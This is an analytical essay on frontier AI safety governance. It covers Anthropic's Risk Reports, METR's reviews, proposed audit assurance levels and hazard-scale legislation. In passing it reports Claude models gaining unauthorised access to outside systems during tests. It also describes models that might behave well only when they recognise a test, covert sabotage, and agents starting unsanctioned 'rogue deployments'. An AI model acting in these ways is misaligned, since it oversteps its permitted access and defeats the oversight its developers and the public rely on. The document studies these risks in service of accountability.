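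In May 2025, the month it first released models with these protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, while an earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that a biological attack by amateurs was more likely to involve a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that thousands of people could use than a theft that only a few employees could carry out.

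That argument is sensible for amateurs with a jailbreak, but it doesn't support reading ASL-3 as a general security grade, because the standard didn't cover a spy on the staff. For internal use and trusted users, the standard also let Anthropic rely on access controls and monitoring instead of the intensive testing required for the public product.

By contrast, the current policy recommends that a developer whose AI can automate AI research protect against malicious insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it alone.

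### The August 2026 report

Under version 3.0, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, has 186 pages and covers three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its coverage date is 15 July, 30 days before publication, which is the longest gap the policy allows. A report may mention later events but isn't guaranteed to include them all.

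The coverage date works like the version and date in a bounded claim. It also matters because the report covers models the public can't use. Anthropic was already using one of them, "Model 2", internally. Model 2 was more capable than Mythos 5, the company's best public model at the time.

The misalignment section is the closest to the assurance cases described earlier. Misalignment here means that a model has aims its developer didn't intend, and the concern is sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Its argument has eight numbered claims.

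| Claim | Subject | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
| 5 | Defences prevent catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | Likely |
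| 6 | Defences prevent catastrophe from the kind in claim 3 | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The analysis of possible threats | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk that someone deliberately made a model misaligned | Low |

Unlike a single overall grade, claims 3 and 6 show that Anthropic has less confidence in its defences against a thoroughly misaligned model than in its evidence that it doesn't have such a model.

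Claim 3 has four lines of support. Experience with earlier models suggests that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely", and experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely". An examination of how Anthropic trained these particular models also suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely", and tests of the models' behaviour suggest that it is "unlikely". The report concludes from these that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

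The conclusion is stronger than any of its supports, which can be legitimate. In the discharge-letter argument, every sub-claim had to be true, so each one added a way to fail. Here, the four lines of evidence all bear on the same question and can reinforce one another. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and someone who started at even odds would reach each figure from that line of evidence alone. If the four are independent, their odds multiply:

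(0.20/0.80) × (0.35/0.65) × (0.35/0.65) × (0.20/0.80) ≈ 0.018

That is a probability of about 1.8%, which most people would call very unlikely. If "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means the defences work 65% of the time, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is 35% of 1.8%, or about 0.6%.

But if the four lines of evidence share a weakness, together they might provide no more assurance than the strongest one alone. The probability of misalignment would then be 20%, and the chance of catastrophe 7%, more than ten times higher. These percentages are invented and show only that the conclusion depends heavily on whether the evidence is independent.

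One possible shared weakness listed in the report's limitations section is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A misaligned model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could mislead the people assessing it, and its predecessors could have done the same. The section lists three other doubts: models may have stronger covert abilities than they seem to, abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. These are defeaters, and two of them directly challenge claims 1 and 4.

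The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment assessment. The review may catch mistakes, but it can't count as independent evidence about whether Claude is misaligned.

### A threshold of two and an estimate of 1.97

The claim about automated AI research has the best public record, because an outside evaluator examined it and Anthropic later changed its position.

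The policy gives two ways to cross this threshold. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

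"Twice the rate" means two years' normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. Twice that rate would give 9 × 9, or 81, in one year.

In August, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner's (2026) newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated from figures in the unredacted report that the factor was 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a yearly improvement of about 76, compared with 81 for a factor of 2.

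"Less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined 1.3. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much. The second condition was also in doubt, because Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, although it thought AI had been important in sustaining the faster trend.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR could accept one claim and dispute another, and readers can see exactly where it disagreed with Anthropic.

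On 10 November, five days after that review, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones. The policy allows this, since it counts acceleration that Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]". Waiting for measurements would be risky, because by the time a trend is visible, the research behind it is finished. But Zinner points out that outsiders can't check the forecasts, since Anthropic redacted some of them. Zinner also found no separate announcement on Anthropic's policy page, where the August report was still the latest dated entry as of 12 November.

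Under the policy, a model that crosses this threshold is "highly capable." An outside review is mandatory when a report covers such a model and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing the company, requests one. A day before the prospectus amendment, Anthropic said in the documentation for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, that it believed, with some uncertainty, that the model had not crossed the threshold. The announcement therefore leaves a gap in the policy, because the company had met the threshold but possibly had no model that triggered the duties attached to it. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, should make clear which reading it has adopted.

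### What changed between February and August

The most widely reported change was the rise in the overall verdict on misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the increase to the incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests.

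In April, Anthropic rated the risk from a model called Mythos Preview as "Very low, but higher than for previous models". When it later assessed Mythos 5, it still called the risk very low, but noted that the general release of a related model, Fable 5, had created new ways for harm to arise. Someone following only the grade would have seen no change until August, when it moved to "low". Without numbers, readers also can't tell whether that move meant the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

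These verdicts are system ratings expressed in words. Anthropic had replaced numbered levels with long arguments, but each argument still ended in a short grade that journalists could quote without the rest of the argument.

Some news coverage misdescribed the report's risk ratings. The rating that rose was for misalignment in high-stakes settings, which the policy defines by its potential to lead to a global catastrophe. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described the report as having one category for catastrophic harms, such as biological weapons, and another for smaller hazards. SC Media repeated this and said the rating for the smaller hazards had risen. A reader of either article could have concluded that the risk of catastrophe was unchanged.

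A second disclosure, which got less attention, was that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on some of its contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious thing in the report and says it affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

The gap began when Anthropic first released models with ASL-3 protections, so for eleven months the label "ASL-3" was accurate for the public product but misleading for these contractors. Most of the 133 million exchanges were probably ordinary work, and The Next Web accepts that a rating of "very low" can still be defended. But the company cannot know 50,000 people well, and the classifiers were meant to stop the rare person with bad intentions.

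### Did separate claims help people find the errors?

METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and published two versions of the review in May because it expected Anthropic to revise the text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence and that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. The August report discussed acceleration, and METR could then check the figures. This exchange would have been much harder if the claim had been that Anthropic "is at ASL-3".

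The contractor gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report, so writing out the argument didn't close it. A claim that "classifiers run on all traffic" would have been easy to test by sending a harmless trigger phrase from every kind of account, but someone would have had to write that claim down and think of contractors. The new policy did at least provide a place to report the failure, because each report must describe noteworthy cases in which safeguards departed from the previous description.

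Access mattered as much as format. METR found the figure of 1.97 because it could read the private report and other internal data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but the reviewers say that it made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change.

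Both reviews also came late. The misalignment review appeared 67 days after the report, and the automated research review appeared 83 days after it. By then, Anthropic was close to releasing models that would supersede the ones the corrections concerned.

### The loss of commitments fixed in advance

The main objection to version 3.0 is that it dropped promises that could have bound the company. Version 2.0 still committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

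A company that makes a promise early commits itself before it knows how much it will have to give up to keep it. Once a valuable model is finished, people inside the company have strong reasons to find an argument for releasing it convincing. Leveson's worry about confirmation bias applies here, with far more money at stake. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally have the final say on whether the argument is good enough.

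Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains that Anthropic takes its thresholds "seriously" but not "literally". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its power to request an external review of the August report. Despite these criticisms, he is no longer sceptical of the reports, because Anthropic disclosed alarming information that it could have kept to itself.

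Anthropic replies that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while its rivals continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic still promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay development until it has.

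The reply has some merit, but those conditions are very hard to meet. Anthropic would need clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models to be sure of its lead, and strong evidence about all of their safeguards for the second promise to apply. It is unlikely to get either in a close race between secretive companies. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions are met.

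The earlier promises were also weaker than they looked. Anthropic changed its threshold for self-replicating models before any model had triggered stricter safeguards under it, and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the month it came into use. It rewrote the definition of dramatic acceleration in April 2026 and again on 8 July, a week before the August report's coverage date. Under the July revision, AI progress at a constant or slowing rate would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. But a threshold isn't much of a constraint if the company that set it can redefine it shortly before applying it, and this is true of both safety levels and argued claims.

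The objection combines two changes that didn't have to happen together. Anthropic moved from levels to arguments and from unconditional promises to conditional ones. It could have adopted arguments and kept its promises unconditional, for example by committing in advance not to release any model until an independent reviewer had accepted the argument about biological weapons.

Anthropic has made smaller commitments of this kind. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal specified a property, a comparison and a deadline, so Anthropic could have failed to meet it.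 But Anthropic judged the result itself, and the policy describes such goals as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic took a much larger precaution in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy permits such a pause at any time. Amodei (2026) announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. The pause is evidence that Anthropic was willing, but a hospital or government that needs to plan ahead would still prefer a requirement, because a company can change its mind.

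### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two of Anthropic's main competitors have kept thresholds that carry consequences, but they apply them to separate kinds of risk rather than to the whole model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has three main categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each, a model can reach "High", meaning it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, or "Critical", meaning it could create new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

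The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, with a more tentative treatment of misalignment. Before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, an argument that the safeguards are good enough.

"High in cybersecurity" is less likely to mislead than an overall level, because it doesn't imply anything about biology. But it is still a hazard level, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards work.

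Fixed thresholds can slow a release when a developer is uncertain about a model's capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities. The article also quotes Anthropic as being less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models' capabilities. Tests with this limitation give a developer reason to wait if it has to rule out a threshold, but under a policy that asks for an argument, the developer has to decide how much the limitation weakens that argument.

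OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made its promises conditional because of the same problem. Each of the three companies makes the first judgement about whether its own models have crossed a threshold.

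## Assurance levels for audits of AI companies

Outsiders have begun to check AI companies' conclusions about their own models, but some checks go much deeper than others. A team that tests a public product for three weeks and a team that inspects a company's computers for two years could both report finding no serious problems, but the second report would deserve far more trust. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI and many co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this difference.

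| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company | Private tests for dangerous abilities; some attempts to break the safeguards | Ready |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; safety cases, decision records and past incidents; staff interviews | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Early to mid-2026 |
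| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full internals of every model; any process or decision | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and physical facilities | Several independent teams; surprise inspections; destructive tests of sample hardware | Possibly late 2027 |

As the level rises, auditors rely less on the company's word. At AAL-1 they accept most of what the company tells them. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not those that take skill to draw out, and they can't tell whether staff do what the documents describe. At AAL-2 they can also catch sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results, but they still assume that the areas they sample are typical and that nobody is deceiving them.

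Sampling is a serious limit if problems are concentrated in a few places. Suppose a company runs 40 AI systems, two of which have a serious flaw, and the auditors examine eight at random. The chance that they miss both is

(32 × 31)/(40 × 39) ≈ 64%

They would have to examine 31 of the 40 to have a 95% chance of including at least one flawed system. That would be close to an AAL-3 audit, in which every activity of the company is in scope.

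AAL-3 auditors should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, as long as their monitoring equipment works. AAL-4 auditors borrow from arms control and assume that the company, or a government behind it, is trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might one day need such audits to verify an agreement on AI safety. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

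### What the level grades

An AAL indicates how confident the auditor is in the audit's conclusions, so a team could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but mostly use favourable examples, because they expect companies to fix problems before an audit is published. That expectation is realistic, but the favourable examples make it easy to confuse a high level with a good result.

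The levels also combine confidence with breadth. An AAL-1 audit covers one system, while an AAL-3 audit covers the whole company. An auditor who studied one narrow question for years with full access would be very confident in the answer, but the audit would not clearly fit any level. Readers therefore need to know an audit's scope as well as its level.

The paper gives a sample conclusion for each level.

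| Level | Part of the sample conclusion | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks" | What a more skilled or patient attacker could get from it |
| AAL-2 | "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment" | Whether the gate, the company's checks before release, is strict enough |
| AAL-3 | "no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold" | Whether the disclosed runs produced safe models |
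| AAL-4 | "compliance with the agreed restrictions on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities" | Whether the restrictions cover the right dangers |

These four conclusions are bounded claims, and the assurance level gives the confidence in each. The AAL-1 example also specifies that the auditors had three weeks and used only the interface available to software developers, but it lacks a model version and an expiry date, and "reliably" is a vague threshold. None is a claim that a company or a model is safe. The four differ in subject as well as confidence, since the first is about what a system can do and the others are mostly about whether the company followed its rules or hid something.

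### How a press release could misuse "AAL-2"

Auditors might spend five months at the company whose model powers the hypothetical discharge-letter product and find that staff skipped the release checks for two of the last five versions. The company could then announce, "We have been independently audited at AAL-2, a level recommended for the world's leading AI developers."

The announcement is accurate, since Brundage and colleagues do recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, but most readers would think the company had passed. Microsoft got similar publicity from the assurance level of Windows 2000, though that evaluation had gone well. The abbreviation adds to the confusion because "AAL-3" differs by one letter from Anthropic's "ASL-3", which describes safeguards.

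The paper's remedy is a standard public summary of the audit's scope, level and conclusions. If the company writes the summary, the auditor attests that it is fair. This would give a careful journalist the information they need, but it wouldn't stop the company from advertising only the level. An auditor could use the contract to forbid the company from quoting the level without the main conclusion.

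### Abstraction errors

A company could also publish only accurate, carefully limited claims and still mislead people about its overall risk. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company from one part of it or from a simplified picture, and they describe four ways this can happen.

An auditor might examine only the flagship product and miss the company's research models, partner previews, customer-specific versions and internal tools with wider permissions, a problem called "portfolio blindness". In "configuration drift", the auditor tests the right model, but the company later gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. For example, a model might refuse a harmful request in a chat but help with it when another program splits the task into steps that look harmless. Finally, a company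 might protect its public interface well but leave its model weights poorly secured. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's filters.

In one real case, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers didn't cover traffic from contractors. An AAL-1 auditor testing the public product would probably have confirmed that the classifiers were running and missed this gap. An AAL-2 auditor would have found it only if they happened to sample that traffic.

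The strongest argument against bounded claims is that the main risk may lie outside all of them. Readers can check what each claim excludes, but they cannot tell from a list of claims whether the list is complete. Narrow claims can make this problem worse if auditors choose whatever is easiest to examine.

However, replacing the claims with one grade for the company wouldn't help if the evidence stayed the same. If a company were rated "A" based on its public product, its contractors would still be unexamined, and readers would have fewer clues that the audit had left the contractors out. Either approach needs evidence that the audit covers everything relevant. The AAL-3 example, a claim that there were no undisclosed training runs above a threshold, provides some of this evidence because it supports the assumption that auditors know about all the large models. A hospital could ask for a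 similar claim about its letters, such as that staff have no other way to send patient notes to the model.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the whole company as the most important unit to audit. Auditors would look at its models and other systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, including who makes safety decisions and whether staff cut corners. If an audit covers only part of the company, the report should list the assumptions under which that part represents the rest. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is withholding, as financial auditors can.

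This is a good answer in principle, but only the top two levels cover a company fully, and neither was feasible when the paper appeared. At AAL-1, auditors knowingly risk several kinds of abstraction error. To report honestly at that level, they would have to admit that their findings show little about the company as a whole.

### Conclusions that lapse

A correct audit conclusion can become false within days if the system's configuration drifts. Brundage and colleagues propose that every certification specify the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the system, and define which changes require a new review. When one of those changes happens, the certification would be automatically flagged or downgraded until someone has checked it.

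They also match the frequency of checks to how fast things change. Auditors might review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and releases and serious incidents as they occur. Software would continuously monitor things like how the public interface behaves.

The difficulty is deciding which changes matter. Suppose a developer makes an important change every six weeks and an auditor takes four weeks to review each one. The certification would be in force for only two weeks in every six. If each review took more than two months, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report did, the certification would never be in force. But if only a completely new model counts as an important change, a company could remove a filter and keep its certification. Brundage and colleagues admit that nobody has agreed on which changes should count as important.

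An audit conclusion can also remain in old press releases after it has lapsed. The paper suggests that an oversight body run a public website showing each company's auditor and latest audit conclusions. Buyers could check it before relying on an old announcement.

### A grade set by the weakest stage

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by Rachel Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, also first appeared in January 2026. Its 1-to-4 grade combines the assessor's access with the system's quality, whereas the AALs keep the two separate. The assessor grades five stages of the system's life (planning, data, modelling, testing and deployment), and the overall grade is the lowest of the five.

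Five stages rated 4, 4, 4, 4 and 2 therefore produce the same overall rating of 2 as five stages all rated 2. There are 3⁵ − 2⁵ = 211 combinations of stage ratings that produce an overall 2, and only one that produces a 4.

The stage grades are themselves set by the weakest of many smaller ratings. The assessor considers 41 topics, such as data collection and monitoring, and rates each one for both process and outcome, making 82 ratings from 1 ("Lagging") to 4 ("Industry-Leading"). A single "Lagging" anywhere limits the system to an overall 2. Suppose a very good developer has a 99% chance of avoiding "Lagging" on each rating, and the ratings are independent. The chance of avoiding it on all of them is

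0.99⁸² ≈ 0.44

so more than half of such developers would still get a 2 or lower.

The same number also means different things for a topic and a stage. A stage scores 3 if its lowest topic scores 2, and 4 if every topic scores at least 3. A manager who hears that data collection "got a 3" needs to ask whether that means the topic or the stage.

The full report would avoid most of these problems because its template shows every rating, the date, the people interviewed and the documents reviewed. The report also includes recommendations for improving each weak topic. Someone who sees only the overall grade gets none of this information. The template does not include an expiry date, although the researchers want assessors to return at several points in a system's life.

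### How the researchers tested the prototype

Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two systems. The first was a tool that a large private firm had used to label business documents but had already retired. They interviewed four of the firm's employees. The second helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. They interviewed seven people there, including three who used the system.

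The interviews revealed that company leaders had pushed for the document tool partly to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. The developers hadn't consulted its intended users enough, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never deployed the tool. A user of the housing tool wanted information about its effects on people and had no way to get any.

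These findings suggest that an assessor should get involved before a team has spent money on a bad idea, but they are weak evidence for the grades. The researchers used the first case to design the rating scheme, so it wasn't an independent test. They also didn't collect data, performance results or documentation from either system, which left the outcome half of the scheme largely untested.

Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance then watched a ten-minute presentation and gave their opinions. Most found the approach comprehensive and thought professionals could learn it easily. One said it would promote "a mutual understanding of what good looks like". But three expected errors, for instance because assessors might judge the same evidence differently. One found the framework too high-level, and another thought it was less suited to general-purpose AI. A corporate lawyer couldn't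 imagine any of their past employers agreeing to a third-party assessment.

Kim and colleagues describe this evidence as exploratory. They write that a proper test of effectiveness would randomly assign organisations to use the framework and follow them over time. Testing the grade would also require showing it to buyers and asking what they inferred, as in the label experiments. Until such tests are done, the evidence better supports using the prototype as an interview guide than as a rating.

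### Audits since January 2026

Few auditors, if any, seem to have adopted the AALs so far. METR has done some of the most prominent outside assessments of AI companies, but the summaries of its main reports from the first half of 2026 don't include an AAL. Brundage and colleagues classified one of METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic as among the first AAL-1 audits, but that was their own label. Brundage describes AVERI in *The Launch of AVERI* as an action-oriented think tank that plans a few pilot audits, so it isn't mainly an auditor either.

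In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It was particularly concerned that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR also said that its confidence depended partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

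In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR graded the main claims separately without assigning an overall level. It also distinguished the quality of Anthropic's reasoning from whether METR agreed with each claim.

| Claim about Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agree |
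| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agree |

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. That answer covered both a 1% chance and a 49% chance, so the survey couldn't support a conclusion of "very low". Five people initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and one never directly answered the question.

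METR had a low opinion of Anthropic's argument but good grounds for agreeing with its conclusion. METR had run its own tests, and nobody had credibly reported the model automating a risky field after months of public use. A buyer should know both of METR's judgments, and a single assurance level for the whole review would have hidden the difference between them. The review covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and METR noted that it didn't apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview, so a headline such as "Evaluator agrees Anthropic's models are low-risk" would have been an abstraction error.

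METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest thing to a company-wide audit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

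This assessment would be hard to place on the AAL scale. Its access to internal models and its attention to whole companies resemble AAL-2, but it covered only one kind of risk over four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March. That window also limits how long the findings remain valid. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so the report can't offer reassurance about December's models.

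METR also disclosed how much it depended on the companies' cooperation. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR avoided comparisons between companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its conclusions. These disclosures are more informative than an assurance level would have been. But without a common scale, auditors have to describe their own rigour, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the assessment the most rigorous independent one of its kind to date. An AAL assigned by another body would be more credible than that description.

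Outside assessors may get deeper access to AI companies. Under *The Frontier Act* (2026), a US bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan, licensed outsiders would assess a developer's policies and practices and its response to detected risks. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot with the outside groups Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with a secure workspace on site and rules on conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Because "embedded" describes only where the assessors work, it could become another label that people mistake for a result.

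## Hazard scales, public grades and the law

Legislators who want to require outside audits first have to define which models and companies need them. They can use a rating to do this, for example with a rule that any model at level 3 needs a federal review before release.

Without such a trigger, officials may have to improvise. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the US government for intervening hurriedly in frontier AI, using powers designed for other purposes and giving the affected company no due process. It wants Congress to fix this with legislation.

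A government scale would also stop developers from grading themselves by their own rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers. Each has its own policy, so a buyer can't easily compare one company's "High" with another's "critical". According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the three leading developers have all retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop them. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked the Senate to have the government set binding standards. RAND reviewed seven US security regimes in older industries, such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and all seven try to improve security by enforcing common standards.

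### A proposal for federal hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. It has no sponsor's name, bill number or statutory text, so it is an outline for a law and not yet a bill.

Under the outline, the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to their models and facilities, and check whether the safeguards match each model's risk.

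A published "level 3" would therefore mean only that a model is dangerous enough to need level 3 safeguards. The examiners would check whether the model has them. Placing those examiners inside the companies is a strong part of the plan because they could see a gap like the one in Anthropic's contractor traffic while it was still open.

The outline doesn't specify who assigns a model its level, or whether a model gets one level overall or a separate one for each danger. With one overall level, a model that is excellent at hacking and poor at biology would either be required to have unnecessary biological safeguards or get a level too low for its hacking ability.

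A rule for military AI is much closer to a bounded claim. It would require defence contractors to disclose known risks and the limitations of their tests, and they could face penalties for knowingly concealing serious risks.

### Nuclear hazard categories

The outline takes nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels as its models, but the two scales run in opposite directions. The Department of Energy assigns category 1 to nuclear facilities where an accident could do significant harm beyond the site, and category 3 to those where the harm would stay close to the source. In biosafety, level 4 is the strictest. An AI scale would have to follow one direction, and officials used to the other could misread it.

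For most nuclear facilities, the category depends on how much radioactive material is present, which staff can measure. The category's main legal effect is to require a safety argument with stated limits. Under federal rules, a contractor that runs a facility in any of the three categories must write a "documented safety analysis" of the hazards and controls, and the department must approve it. The contractor reviews the analysis every year and must check whether any proposed change goes beyond what it covered.

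### What a biosafety level grades

The CDC and the National Institutes of Health, two US health agencies, describe four biosafety levels.

| Level | Typical agents | Examples of containment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill | Open benches and a sink for washing hands |
| 2 | Agents of moderate hazard, such as salmonella | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that creates splashes or aerosols |
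| 3 | Agents that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Two self-closing doors; air that flows inward |
| 4 | Agents that are often fatal and hard to treat, such as Marburg virus | Full-body suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets |

A biosafety level describes the containment needed for particular work with a particular agent. A separate scale of "risk groups", also numbered 1 to 4, grades the agents themselves. The two numbers often, but not always, match. For anthrax bacteria, the agencies recommend level 2 for examining patients' samples and level 3 for growing the bacteria in large quantities, because the second job is more likely to put a dangerous amount into the air. Before work begins, the laboratory assesses the procedure, the quantity and the skill of the staff.

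"A BSL-3 laboratory" is therefore one that can provide level 3 containment. The label doesn't mean that everything done there is safe. In June 2014, staff in a CDC level 3 laboratory used an inadequate method to kill anthrax bacteria, then sent the samples to laboratories with less protection, where the first laboratory's doors and airflow could no longer contain them. Dozens of employees were potentially exposed, though none fell ill.

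US law adds a registration for the most dangerous agents. This registration looks much more like a bounded claim because it covers specified agents, activities and premises, and lasts no more than three years.

An AI scale could also distinguish the agent from the work, with one number for what a model can do without safeguards, like a risk group, and another for the protections a particular use needs. A hospital product with one button for drafting letters might need fewer protections than the same model with internet access and no filters. But the button would provide no protection if someone could steal the model's weights from the hospital's server, so the assessment would also have to cover theft. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, inspired by biosafety levels, originally used the same name for both numbers.

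### Measuring the danger

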